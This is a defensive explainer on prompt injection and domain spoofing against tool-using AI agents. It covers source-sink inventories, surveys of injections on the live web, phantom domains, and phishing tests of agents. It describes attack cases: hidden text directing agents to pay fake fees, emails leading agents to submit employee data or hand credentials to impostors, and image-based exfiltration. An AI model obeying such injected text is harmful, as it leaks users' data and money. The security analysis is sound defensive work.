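# Prompt injection and domain spoofing against AI agents that reach external services: routes and defences

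## How an agent reaches outside services, and how it can be sent to the wrong one

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a browser, a code runner or calls to online services. Most useful tasks require it to contact other computers, called hosts, which exposes it to two kinds of attack. In domain spoofing, an attacker uses a domain name that passes for another party's, so the agent may contact a host that does not belong to the party the user had in mind. In prompt injection, the agent may contact the right host, but the host returns text containing a stranger's instruction, and the model follows it.

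Agents connected to personal accounts are now consumer products. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, has an agent mode that clicks and types on web pages, with access to any account the user is logged in to in that browser. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) advises people to keep the agent logged out of sites the task does not require.

### One request from start to finish

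Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's price page, whose address, or URL, is `https://shop.supplier.example/prices`. The scheme, `https`, sets how the agent connects. The host name, `shop.supplier.example`, identifies the computer to contact, and the path, `/prices`, identifies a page there. A URL may also end in a query, a string of extra values after a question mark.

When an agent fetches a web page, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the tool and the URL, and ordinary software reads the call and makes the connection. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a documentation page for developers, describes this sequence for the company's Claude models. Anthropic lets the tool fetch only URLs that have already appeared in the conversation, for instance in a user's message or an earlier search result. This rule is meant to stop the model from composing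 a URL that contains private data. But Willison (2026), a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, reported in July that Ayush Paul had found a flaw in the design.

Next the software looks up the host name in the Domain Name System (DNS), a distributed directory that returns a numeric network address. Whoever controls a domain decides which address the directory returns for it. The registered domain at the end of a host name determines who controls that name. The holder of `supplier.example` can put any label in front of it without asking anyone, but a name that begins with `supplier.example` and ends in a different registered domain belongs to the holder of that other domain.

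Sonatype's *CVE-2026-24052*, an entry in a vulnerability database, describes a flaw in how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checked domain names. The program could fetch from certain trusted domains without the user's consent, but it checked only the beginning of the name, so an outsider could have registered a domain that passed. Version 1.0.111 fixed the flaw.

Under most top-level domains (the last part of the name, such as `.com`), almost anyone can register an unregistered name for a modest annual fee. The registrar selling the name does not usually check whether it resembles a company's name. When a holder stops paying, the name becomes available to register again. Language models sometimes generate plausible names that nobody has registered yet, known as phantom domains.

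Once the software has the numeric address, it opens an encrypted connection using Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind `https`. The server presents a certificate, a file in which a certificate authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular domain name. The software checks that the name matches the one it asked for, that it recognises the authority, and that the server holds the matching key. These checks make it very hard for someone intercepting the connection to pose as the named host.

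Certificates reveal little about a site's owner. To issue the most common type, a domain-validated certificate, an authority requires only that the applicant show control of the domain name, for example by placing a file on the site. Let's Encrypt (2015), an authority then about to start issuing such certificates, stated that they carry no information about a site's content, its reputation or who runs it. The holder of a lookalike domain can therefore obtain a valid certificate for it. Some certificates do include a vetted company name, but most client software accepts both types. Google retired the lock icon in its Chrome browser partly for this reason. Nearly all phishing sites use HTTPS and so displayed the lock too, according to the 2023 announcement quoted in HKCERT's *Google will remove secure website indicators in Chrome 117*.

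The server may now answer with a redirect, a reply that gives a new address instead of a page. Businesses use redirects for ordinary reasons, such as moving to a new site. The software repeats the lookup and the certificate check for the new name, and both can succeed because neither compares the new name with the old one. If someone approved the original address, that approval does not cover the host that finally supplies the text.

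Finally, the software extracts the page's text and adds it to the model's context, the running sequence from which the model produces its next output. The context now contains the user's request, the operator's standing instructions and the supplier's page. Every fetch also sends the host the full URL, including the query, and Anthropic notes that publishers may retain whatever the URL contains. So a tool that only reads pages is also a channel for egress (traffic out of the agent's environment), and an attacker can use it for exfiltration (sending private data to a party not entitled to it).

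### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

The problem with that single sequence became public in September 2022, when Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered to developers, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained a contrary instruction. This happened even when the developer's prompt warned of such tricks. A day later, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) named the problem "prompt injection", by analogy with a well-known flaw in database programs. That same week, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot built on GPT-3, and users quickly got it to post political threats.

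In those cases the attacker typed directly into the application, and the victim was the operator who had built it. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described the indirect form, in which the attacker plants text where the application is likely to retrieve it. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser, including text the user could not see. They compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, because the text can influence which other services the application calls. Even an honest supplier's price page could contain a customer review written for AI agents to read.

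### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Developers wrap each stretch of text in role tags, which label it as coming from the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning, and they train the model to treat tool output only as information. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the tags have any effect inside the model. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each of five tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag.

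The researchers then applied the probe to an ordinary conversation about gardening. For text in the style of the model's reasoning, the probe gave an average probability of 85% that it was reasoning. The average was 83% after they removed every tag and 85% when they tagged the whole conversation as the user's, so style outweighed the label. These figures come from a single model, but the team found the same pattern in others. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probe measured the least confusion about roles and 70% of the time where it measured the most.

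Better training might narrow this gap, but Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove that training cannot guarantee to close it in models of the present design. They require that decisions such as authorising a tool depend only on what untrusted text means, never on how it is encoded. One step of the proof concerns guessing from an internal representation whether trusted or untrusted text produced it. If both are equally likely, the best possible guesser errs with probability ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of representations, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never overlap. A word receives the same initial vector wherever it occurs, so the distributions overlap at the model's input and the error cannot be zero. Deeper in the network, where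 the surrounding text has changed the vectors, the paper assumes that the distributions overlap, which is plausible given the results of Ye and colleagues.

The rest of the proof is that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that produces the tool decision, and that finite training cannot certify behaviour over an unlimited number of encodings. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it gives no failure rate for a well-trained model, and that rate could be low. It does not apply where something outside the model, such as a policy engine, decides whether a tool may run.

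Current practice does not guarantee separation. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls most attempts at separation best-effort heuristics.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, but the comparison can mislead because SQL injection has a cure. In SQL injection, a careless program pastes a visitor's input into a query written in SQL, a database language, and the database executes part of the input as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the command and the value separately, so the database can never interpret the value as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models, but by April 2023 he thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, on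 the current architecture.

In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a database handles commands and values by different mechanisms, so a fix can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, so it has no such difference to enforce. Detecting attacks, marking the data and training the model to favour instructions all try to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, and David C recommends some of them, but he worries about developers who expect a complete fix and build accordingly. He wants them to assume some attacks will succeed, to use ordinary software to limit what the system can then do, and to drop the use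 case if it cannot bear the remaining risk. He fears a repeat of SQL injection attacks, which peaked around 2010, when websites had come to depend on databases and few had protected them.

The companies that sell agents largely agree that prompt injection may never be fully solved, even though admitting this is against their commercial interest. OpenAI considers a full solution unlikely ever to be found, and Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says this is not a problem one can solve and move on from.

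Most attacks nonetheless fail. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) attributes the failure of the attempts OpenAI knows of to extract secrets from ChatGPT mainly to training the model to refuse. Successful attacks have come to resemble the social engineering con artists use on people. In 2025, outside researchers reported an email that read like routine office correspondence and succeeded in half of the tests. Catching such a message is much like detecting a lie, and a filter often lacks the context that would expose it.

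### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

Programs that act on authority from more than one party are an old problem in computer security. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the company lost its billing information.

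Hardy pointed out that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when they later granted the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources and no way to indicate which one it was using. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. Users can then pass on only rights they already have.

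An agent with a user's logins is a deputy in Hardy's sense, because it takes text from strangers while holding the user's authority. David C borrows Hardy's term but regards a language model as "inherently confusable". In his view, engineers can't repair it as they could a classical confused deputy, so they have to restrict its authority instead.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that data theft becomes possible when one agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. In the incidents he lists, which begin with ChatGPT in April 2023, vendors usually closed the channel through which the data had left. The combination is easy to create by accident. Willison notes that ordinary Claude chat has it, because it can draw on memories of past conversations and open web pages.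 Users who connect tools from several makers may also create it without any one vendor being able to notice.

The trifecta covers data theft but not other harms. In a demonstration against Atlas, OpenAI planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, it sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. The attack stole no data, but source-and-sink analysis covers cases like it by matching each way of influencing an agent with the actions that do harm if misdirected.

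### Two routes to the wrong host

An attacker can bring an agent to the wrong host by steering it or by giving it a false address. A steered agent may start at a genuine page and leave it because of an instruction in the text. An agent given a false address does exactly what the user asked, but the address leads to a host the user did not intend. A valid certificate does not protect against steering, because the supplier's real site can deliver third-party text over a secure connection. The page at a false address may contain nothing worse than altered bank details, so a filter for suspicious instructions does not help there.

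The two routes combine when a lookalike site serves an injected instruction, or when an injected instruction supplies the false address. Instructions that supply an address already exist on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports 15,387 confirmed injections on 11,722 pages, drawn from a search of 1.2 billion URLs and results from two internet-scanning services. One template, copied 1,262 times on a single host, instructs AI readers to send the user to another domain. In a sweep of the public web published in April 2026, Google found a page that lures AI readers to a second address, where a stream of text never finishes loading.

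Most of this material is fairly harmless. Site operators themselves had placed 78% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected, many of them to deter scrapers or expose bots, and only 13 were meant to extract data. About 70% were in parts of the response that a browser does not display, such as headers and comments. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models that received plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. Google also judged the attempts unsophisticated, although malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Both teams searched public pages for known phrasings and would probably have missed anything like the office email that OpenAI describes, so their counts are best read as minimums.

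### What a defender can see at each layer

Defenders can intervene at three layers. At the network layer, they can see which host the agent contacts, when, and how much data it exchanges, but usually not the encrypted contents or the purpose. At the identity layer, they can see whose credentials a request carries, what those credentials permit, and whether the host has proved that it controls its name. At the policy layer, they can see the proposed tool call and its details before it runs and, if the system keeps track, where the text that led to the call came from.

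*LivePI* (2026), a benchmark that exposes agents to indirect prompt injection, includes a policy layer of this type. The layer applies fixed rules to the tool's name and other details of each requested call to determine whether the call may run. A separate filter checks the prompt for suspicious text but does not control tools.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. Chu divides the agent into seven layers that differ from these three, but the argument still applies. An allowlist, which names the permitted destinations and refuses all others, does not stop an injected instruction that uses a permitted site. A policy rule that approves a domain by name also does not detect that the domain recently changed owners.

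## Listing what can steer the agent and where it can send data

Before choosing a control at any layer, a defender needs to list the sources, which are the channels through which outsiders can get text to the model, and the sinks, which are the actions that could do harm if misdirected. An attacker needs one of each, so a defender can block an attack by removing either or by keeping the two apart.

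OpenAI described its use of this method for ChatGPT in March 2026. It says the danger usually comes from combining untrusted outside content with the ability to send information to a third party, follow a link or use a tool. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives definitions that a developer can apply to each tool. A tool is a source if its output may contain text an attacker controls, and a sink if calling it may have an effect that matters for security. Web search and reading email are sources, while sending email, running code and posting data to a web address are sinks. Some tools are both. Fetching a page, for example, brings in outside text and sends the full URL to the host.

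### What belongs on each list

Web pages and incoming emails are the obvious sources of text that can steer the agent. Enquiry forms, support tickets and shared documents are easier to miss because the agent reads them from the organisation's own systems, but outsiders may have written them. Tool descriptions, which the model reads to learn what each tool does, come from whoever made the tool. Link previews, the short summaries that messaging software shows under a link, take their text from the linked page. Khodayari and colleagues found injections in the page metadata used for those previews.

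The list should show who can write to each item. Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, had an AI assistant that answered questions about a customer's recent transactions. The bank's database stores a description of each transaction, but the sender writes it, so a stranger can add text by sending money. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, showed that a transfer of €0.02 was enough to get an injected instruction to the assistant when the customer asked an ordinary question about recent payments.

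Sinks include web requests, outgoing messages, payments and commands run on a computer. Writes to shared services, such as a comment on a public code repository, also count because outsiders may be able to read them. Images count too, since the software displaying a reply may fetch them from another host. The reply itself is also a sink. In the Bunq demonstration, the assistant showed the customer a phishing message inside the bank's own app, where people have good reason to trust what they read.

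### Why OpenAI compares injection to social engineering

Early prompt injections could be as simple as a direct instruction to AI agents, edited into a Wikipedia article. Models have become better at ignoring these, and OpenAI says attackers have turned to social engineering. Its engineers therefore compare an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so its software caps refunds and flags suspicious emails. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a human in the agent's position would work under, and to build the same controls for the agent.

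The office email that outside researchers reported in 2025 shows how such an attack works. The user had asked ChatGPT for deep research on the day's emails and told it to check every source that might describe a process for new employees. The email was disguised as a colleague's follow-up on a restructuring. Its list of ordinary office tasks included submitting an employee's name and address to an outside service, which it described as a routine compliance step that the assistant had permission to carry out. The source in this attack was the inbox, and the sink was the submission to the outside service. The agent was supposed to read the email, but it should not have accepted the email's claim that it had permission to submit the data.

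The 50% success rate in testing applies to one email and one request, which told the agent to read widely and follow up on what it found. OpenAI doesn't report the number of trials, so the result shows that such an attack can work, but not how often attacks succeed in general. In case the model is persuaded, OpenAI added a check called Safe Url, which looks for information from the conversation in outgoing requests. If it finds any, it either asks the user to confirm or blocks the request.

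### A worked inventory for a sales assistant

Suppose a company puts an enquiry form on its website. A salesperson asks an assistant to summarise each enquiry and draft an answer. The assistant reads the form entry, looks up customer records and displays a formatted reply in the salesperson's browser. It cannot send email or change a record.

| Item | Role | Who can write or receive it | Does the task need it? |
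|---|---|---|---|
| Message field of the enquiry form | Source | Anyone on the web can write it | Yes |
| Notes in customer records | Source and private data | Staff write them, sometimes pasting in customers' emails | Yes |
| Words of the reply | Sink | The salesperson receives them | Yes |
| Links in the reply | Sink | Any host, if the salesperson clicks | Sometimes |
| Remote images in the reply | Sink | Any host, as soon as the reply appears | No |

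Two sources and three sinks make six pairs. The next step is to mark each pair where text from the source can still be in the model's context when the sink is available. Here all six qualify, because the assistant reads, looks things up and replies in a single run.

The dangerous pair is the form's message field and remote images. Anyone can write to the field, and the browser requests images without a person's approval. If the model follows an injected instruction, it can put a customer's details in an image's address, and the browser's request then sends them to a host the attacker controls. ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that researchers disclosed in 2025, involved the same pair.

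The company can also remove the remote-image sink without losing anything the salesperson needs, which is text and perhaps bold type or a table. None of these requires a request to another host. If the design calls for a logo, the application can supply its own copy. Turning off remote images eliminates two of the six pairs, including the worst. Links still need a control, and the reply's text can still mislead, although the salesperson can compare it with the original enquiry. The company could also restrict each lookup to the person who sent the enquiry, which would limit what any remaining pair could leak.

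A source and a sink belong on the list as a pair if the source text can be present when the agent decides what to do, whether or not any of that text is copied to the sink. Listing only pairs where data is supposed to pass from source to sink misses attacks in which outside text changes the agent's choice of action. In one test case built by Cai and colleagues, a search result contains an instruction to send all findings to an outside address, presented as a compliance rule. The agent then calls a different tool from the one intended for its workflow. It sends out its own research, so comparing the outgoing data with the search result would reveal little.

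### How often injection appears on the live web

An inventory shows where an attack could happen, and several teams have tried to measure how many people are attempting one. Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. Two reviewers then sorted the matches, handling near-identical ones in groups. The reviewers confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches, so counting phrases without review would have more than doubled the result. The rest included tutorials, code samples and news about prompt injection. Most of the initial matches in Google's own sweep were also educational or research material.

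The confirmed injections were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or roughly 8 pages and 11 hosts in every million examined. The team's larger total of 15,387 includes cases from two scanning services, but the team searched those services directly for injection phrases, so those cases cannot be used to estimate a rate. Rates were lower on the most popular sites, but even there, job listings and shopping were among the topics with higher rates.

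Most of the injections were meant to obstruct automated readers. The researchers classed 8,894 as attempts to disrupt AI systems, nearly all by making them produce useless output. Another 4,093 were attempts to restrict the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, 3,096 to expose bots, and 1,521 to promote a product, site or person. The researchers counted some injections under more than one aim and could not identify an aim for 2,632. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time.

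*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes more hostile cases from the company's own monitoring. In four of its twelve examples, a page tried to make an agent spend or send money, through a subscription, a donation, a purchase of running shoes and a $5,000 transfer. Another page, advertising military-style glasses, contained 24 injection attempts aimed at AI systems that review advertisements. Across all of Unit 42's detections, the most common aim was again irrelevant output, at 28.6%, followed by destruction of data, at 14.2%. Unit 42 does not give the total number of detections, so these shares cannot be converted into a rate.

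OpenAI's claim that effective injections resemble social engineering is compatible with both of these reports, since it concerns the attacks that work best and neither report's count measures those. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of their injections directly told the model to abandon its task, which they contrast with subtle persuasion, while Unit 42 classed 85.2% of the methods it saw as social engineering. Much of the gap comes from definitions, since Unit 42's category includes crude claims of special authority, such as telling the model that it is in a developer mode. The search method also matters, because a search for known phrasings mostly finds direct orders. OpenAI's claim rests mainly on its own experience, which outsiders cannot check.

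The public rate is a poor guide for the sales assistant. Common Crawl does not contain a company's enquiry forms, tickets or inboxes, and a person who wants the company's customer records can write to the form directly. The rate is more useful for an agent that browses widely, but a site's owner can make such an agent more likely to visit by manipulating search results.

### Attempts seen and harm confirmed

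A planted instruction does harm only if an agent reads it, the model follows it and a sink carries out the action. Web surveys show only that such instructions exist. Google found few injections aimed at stealing data, and the one it published appeared to be a site author's experiment. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of an injection defeating an ad-checking system in actual use.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models follow such text, but only while summarising a page, without any tools. The low compliance they measured on HTML and raw server responses partly reflects failure to complete the task rather than resistance. Models produced no usable answer in 20.3% of the HTML trials and 25.8% of the raw-response trials, because the pages were too long for some models. In six other trials, a model identified the injection and obeyed it anyway.

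*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026 by another security company, Zscaler, comes closer to measuring harm. Zscaler's researchers found a site posing as the documentation for a Python software library. Hidden text told AI agents that they needed a $3 licence to fix an error. The site also accepted payment of about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, and human visitors saw the same payment options. The researchers built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models in a sandbox (a restricted environment). Four models made the payment.

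A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text saying that it was the official address. Two of the 26 models accepted it, each under a different test condition. When the researchers supplied the real DeBank site for comparison, no model accepted the fake.

The payments took place in a test with no real money at risk, although Zscaler describes the results as "measurable real-world impact". The wallet named on the first site had received funds, but only in amounts larger than the one the site requested. Zscaler suggests the attacker may have used the wallet in earlier schemes. Amit Banker, the company's director of security research, told SC Media that he suspects the attacker chose the small price to avoid fraud alerts and stay within an agent's spending limit. If he is right, victims might not notice their losses, so the lack of reports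 would be weak evidence that nobody paid, though it would not be evidence that anyone did.

Retellings can lose this distinction. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, attributes financial losses to the two campaigns, but its summary is labelled as AI-generated, and Zscaler's report describes no such losses. Adding up reports can also mislead, because different companies can report parts of the same activity. Unit 42 and Zscaler both list the same running-shoe site, which Zscaler links to the operator of the fake documentation site.

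Defenders can conclude that people are planting instructions and that some current models will act on them, although none of these reports confirms a victim. The sales assistant is still worth fixing, because anyone can exploit the dangerous pair and removing it has no downside.

### How inventories fail

Developers usually start with the tools the model can call, so they overlook requests that other software makes on its behalf. For example, a browser loads an image in the agent's reply. In EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, data could leave through an image that loaded automatically. A messaging service fetches a linked page to build a preview, which reveals the link's full address to the page's host before anyone clicks. A defender can look for these requests by running the agent on ordinary tasks, recording every connection made by the agent and by the software that displays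 its output, and comparing those connections with the list.

An inventory also goes out of date when someone adds a tool, and there can be a lot to track. For *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, Cui (2026) wrote a program that scans an agent's source code, without running it, for operations that could affect security, such as running commands or contacting other hosts. Across 67 code repositories, the program listed 23,866 candidates, or about 356 per repository. It found signs that a recognised input could influence 41% of them, and it found a visible guard, such as an allowlist or permission check, near 13%.

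Not all of the other 87% are vulnerabilities. The program's criteria are broad, and it found explicit links to an agent framework, the code through which a model gets its tools, for only 3% of the candidates. Cui assembled 22 cases in which the behaviour had been reproduced. Of these, 20 were guarded, one was a confirmed vulnerability and one was awaiting disclosure. Those 22 are too few, and too selectively chosen, to give a rate for the rest. Such a program is useful because a developer can run it again after every change. It took 51 minutes to cover all 67 repositories.

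Cui notes that plugins, tools registered while the program is running and tools on remote servers can hide connections from an analyst reading the source code. The user may add one of these without the developer's knowledge. If someone connected the sales assistant to a company chat service, its replies could trigger link previews and its inputs would include other people's messages. Each new connection therefore needs its own entry, and every pair it creates must be checked, before the agent can use it.

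A user can also expose an agent by installing software that seems unrelated to it. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a weakness that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The extension ran any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicked, but it did not check that the click came from a person. Another extension in the same browser could therefore start a task that read the user's email, documents or calendar. An inventory limited to outside text would have missed that other extension, because it supplied only a click.

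An inventory that considers one session at a time misses data that the agent carries between sessions in its memory. In another test case by Cai and colleagues, an agent saves a document containing a confidential forecast to its memory on the first day. On the fourth day, a user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the forecast and writes it into the report. A check of either session alone would find no dangerous pair, because the first contains a source but only a harmless-looking save, and the second contains a sink but the text seems to come from the agent's own notes.

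The remedy is to list saving to memory as a sink and reading from memory as a source, and to store a record of where each saved text came from. Cai and colleagues built an auditing program that keeps such records and reconstructs the path from source to sink. On their own benchmark of 400 scenarios, the program found 93.5% of the flows, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct. The benchmark was built around the kinds of flow the program targets, so results on other agents may be worse. The program also works from logs after the event, so it can reveal a missing source-sink pair but can't stop the first leak.

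Ordinary records can act as an agent's memory, even if no feature is called that. If a salesperson pastes a stranger's enquiry into the notes of a customer record, the assistant will read the stranger's text whenever it opens that record, perhaps months later and for a different colleague. The table therefore lists those notes as a source, even though only staff can edit them.

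## Checking that an address belongs to the service it names

Removing a dangerous sink leaves the agent with the connections it needs for its work. For each of those, the operator needs to know that the address leads to the service the user has in mind. A valid certificate cannot prove this, so something has to check the name itself against a reliable record of the correct one.

### Where an agent gets its addresses

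An agent can get an address from the operator's configuration, the user, a search result, a page or message it has read, or the model's own guess, listed roughly from most to least trustworthy. How far to trust an address depends on who chose it and whether an outsider could have influenced the choice.

A developer can copy a payment service's address from the contract into a configuration file, and a colleague can review it. If the agent cannot edit the file, no text it reads later will change the address. The main weakness is that the address can become outdated. If the service lets the domain expire, a stranger may register it.

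Users know which service they want, but they may paste in a link from an email without looking at it closely. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with fictional services on an isolated system. When the user supplied a deceptive link and asked the agent to sign in, the seven models submitted account information in 19.9% to 76.7% of cases. The paper reports that agents rarely verify a destination unless prompted to, and that they treat a link from the user as already authorised. An operator should accept the user's choice of service but still check that the URL belongs to it.

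Search results are less reliable, because attackers can buy advertisements or manipulate rankings. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents a shop posing as the supermarket chain ALDI that held the top sponsored place in a Google search for a television. AI search engines have made similar mistakes. Search Engine Journal reports that Perplexity, asked for the login page of Wells Fargo, a US bank, returned a phishing page on Google Sites, a free hosting service. The page was the first source Perplexity listed, according to SC Media.

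Anyone who can write to a page can choose the links on it. *Phishing for Agents* summarises an early experiment by Ang Li and colleagues at Columbia University, who posted links on Reddit to a site they controlled. The agents they tested, including Anthropic's Computer Use, followed the links and gave up card details in 10 out of 10 trials. *LoginTrap* (2026) reported an average success rate of 86% in directing web agents to false login pages.

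The model's own guess comes last because nobody chose the address. In 2025, Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reported the results of asking a model (GPT-4.1, according to SC Media) where to log in to the services of 50 brands. The questions were ones a user might ordinarily ask. Of the 131 host names in the model's answers, 34% did not belong to the brand. Nearly 30% were unregistered, parked or inactive, and another 5% belonged to unrelated businesses.

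Models guess addresses much more accurately for services that appear often in their training data. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) tested six models on the addresses of projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The models invented the address 0.9% of the time for projects from before 2019 and 92.4% of the time for projects from 2025. Netcraft likewise found more errors for regional banks and credit unions than for large brands. For a famous old service, a guess may well be safer than a link in a stranger's email, but the operator can't reliably tell from the model's output whether the address was recalled or invented.

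A wrongly guessed address can also remain in use after the conversation ends. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) points out that programs written by models may load files from domains that do not exist or have expired. Anyone who registers such a domain can supply part of the program.

### Unit 42's study of phantom domains

The largest study of invented addresses is Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026. Unit 42 built a system that gathered information about 913 brands and wrote 685,339 prompts about their online services. It ran the prompts on two small, low-cost models, which it did not name, released in April and June 2025. It also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words.

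The answers contained 2.1 million different URLs. Security services had already flagged 13,229, or 0.61%, as malicious, and about two-thirds of those were linked to malware. Unit 42 put another 1.9% in a high-risk group that also includes parked pages and adult content. A further 809,455 URLs, or 37%, did not resolve, meaning the lookup found no working host. The rate was 44.6% for one model and 27.5% for the other. Even at the most predictable temperature setting, 34.6% of URLs failed to resolve.

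Unit 42 reports that the unresolved URLs yielded about 250,000 domain names that an attacker could register. This number is hard to reconcile with the report's breakdown of those URLs. An invented path on a registered domain accounted for 49.7% of them, and an invented subdomain of a registered domain accounted for 39.5%. Only 10.8%, about 87,630 URLs, had an invented root domain, which is the part a person can register. That leaves at most about 87,630 names to register, and fewer if some URLs share a domain.

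Unit 42 does not reconcile the two figures, saying only that it extracted the parent domain from each unresolved URL and kept the unregistered ones. Either the 250,000 includes domains that are already registered or the breakdown is wrong. The breakdown is somewhat doubtful because a DNS lookup uses only the host name, so an invented path should not stop a URL from resolving.

The researchers then watched for new registrations of the names on their list. On 8 March 2026, both models produced addresses at every temperature under a name resembling a national postal service's online marketplace. An attacker registered that name 23 days later and used it for a phishing site that collected payment details and identity documents. In another case, on 18 February, the models produced a name resembling a postal service's app. An attacker registered it 51 days later and used it to distribute a malicious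 Android app.

Unit 42 lists four other cases. One attacker registered two names resembling those of betting companies within 18 minutes of each other, 45 and 40 days after the models had produced them. Someone re-registered a name resembling a European bank's after 35 days. An attacker had already held the fourth name, which resembled that of a bank in the United Arab Emirates, for 11 months when the models produced it.

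These cases show that attackers and models produce the same names, but not that the attackers got the names from a model. People have long made phishing domains by adding a word such as "login" or "business" to a brand, and models trained on human writing will produce the same combinations. In the 23-day case, files on the server showed that the attacker had built the site with an AI coding assistant, but Unit 42 reports no evidence that the assistant suggested the domain. It also reports no victim whom an AI system sent to any of these sites. Unit 42 does not say how many names on its list someone eventually registered, so readers cannot tell whether the list predicts attacks better than a list of brand names with common words added.

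Unit 42 wrote its prompts to elicit errors, for example by exploiting models' tendency to accept a question's premise, so the percentages don't estimate how often an agent goes wrong in normal use. It also tested only small models from 2025, and its parent company sells products that Unit 42 recommends as defences against this threat. Netcraft's smaller test is a better guide to ordinary questions, although the model it tested is just as old.

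In the study, Unit 42 saw new domains carry malicious content within hours of registration, before anyone could have reported them. A check that looks for past reports of abuse will therefore pass a phantom domain on the day it becomes dangerous.

### How agents behave when the site or sender is false

The earliest well-known tests are now mainly of historical interest. In 2025, *Scamlexity*, from the security company Guardio, described trials of Comet, a Perplexity browser that can act for its user. Guardio made a fake Walmart shop and asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs Comet entered the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking. In others it refused or left the checkout to the user. Guardio also sent a fake Wells Fargo email that linked to a real phishing page. Comet opened the link and encouraged the user to sign in.

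Guardio does not say how many times it ran its tests, so its results show only that these failures were possible. In a separate test, iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* found that Comet would fill a shopping basket but would not enter payment details.

Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) tested a newer agent, built on the OpenClaw platform, managing a company mailbox full of invented business data. The researchers ran the agent with two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and two sets of standing instructions. One set covered only productivity, while the other also told the agent to beware of phishing and verify senders.

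The agent did fairly well against false websites. When an email offered a gift card, the agent with basic instructions opened the phishing site and entered made-up details before recognising the fraud, while the agent with stricter instructions refused at once. Varonis also asked it to connect a malicious application through Google's genuine sign-in page. With either set of instructions, the agent looked up where the application would send the user afterwards, judged the site suspicious and stopped.

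The agent did badly against false senders. An impostor wrote from an outside Gmail account under the name of the agent's team leader, asking for access to a test system during a supposed emergency. The agent searched the mailbox and sent back cloud access keys, database passwords and server logins. When another impostor made a casual request, it sent a list of 247 customers. The agent failed both tests under both sets of instructions. Varonis doesn't give the number of runs either, but a larger benchmark found similar weaknesses. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested 11 models against attackers posing as trusted contacts. Every model fell for some of the attacks, and verification rates stayed below 32%.

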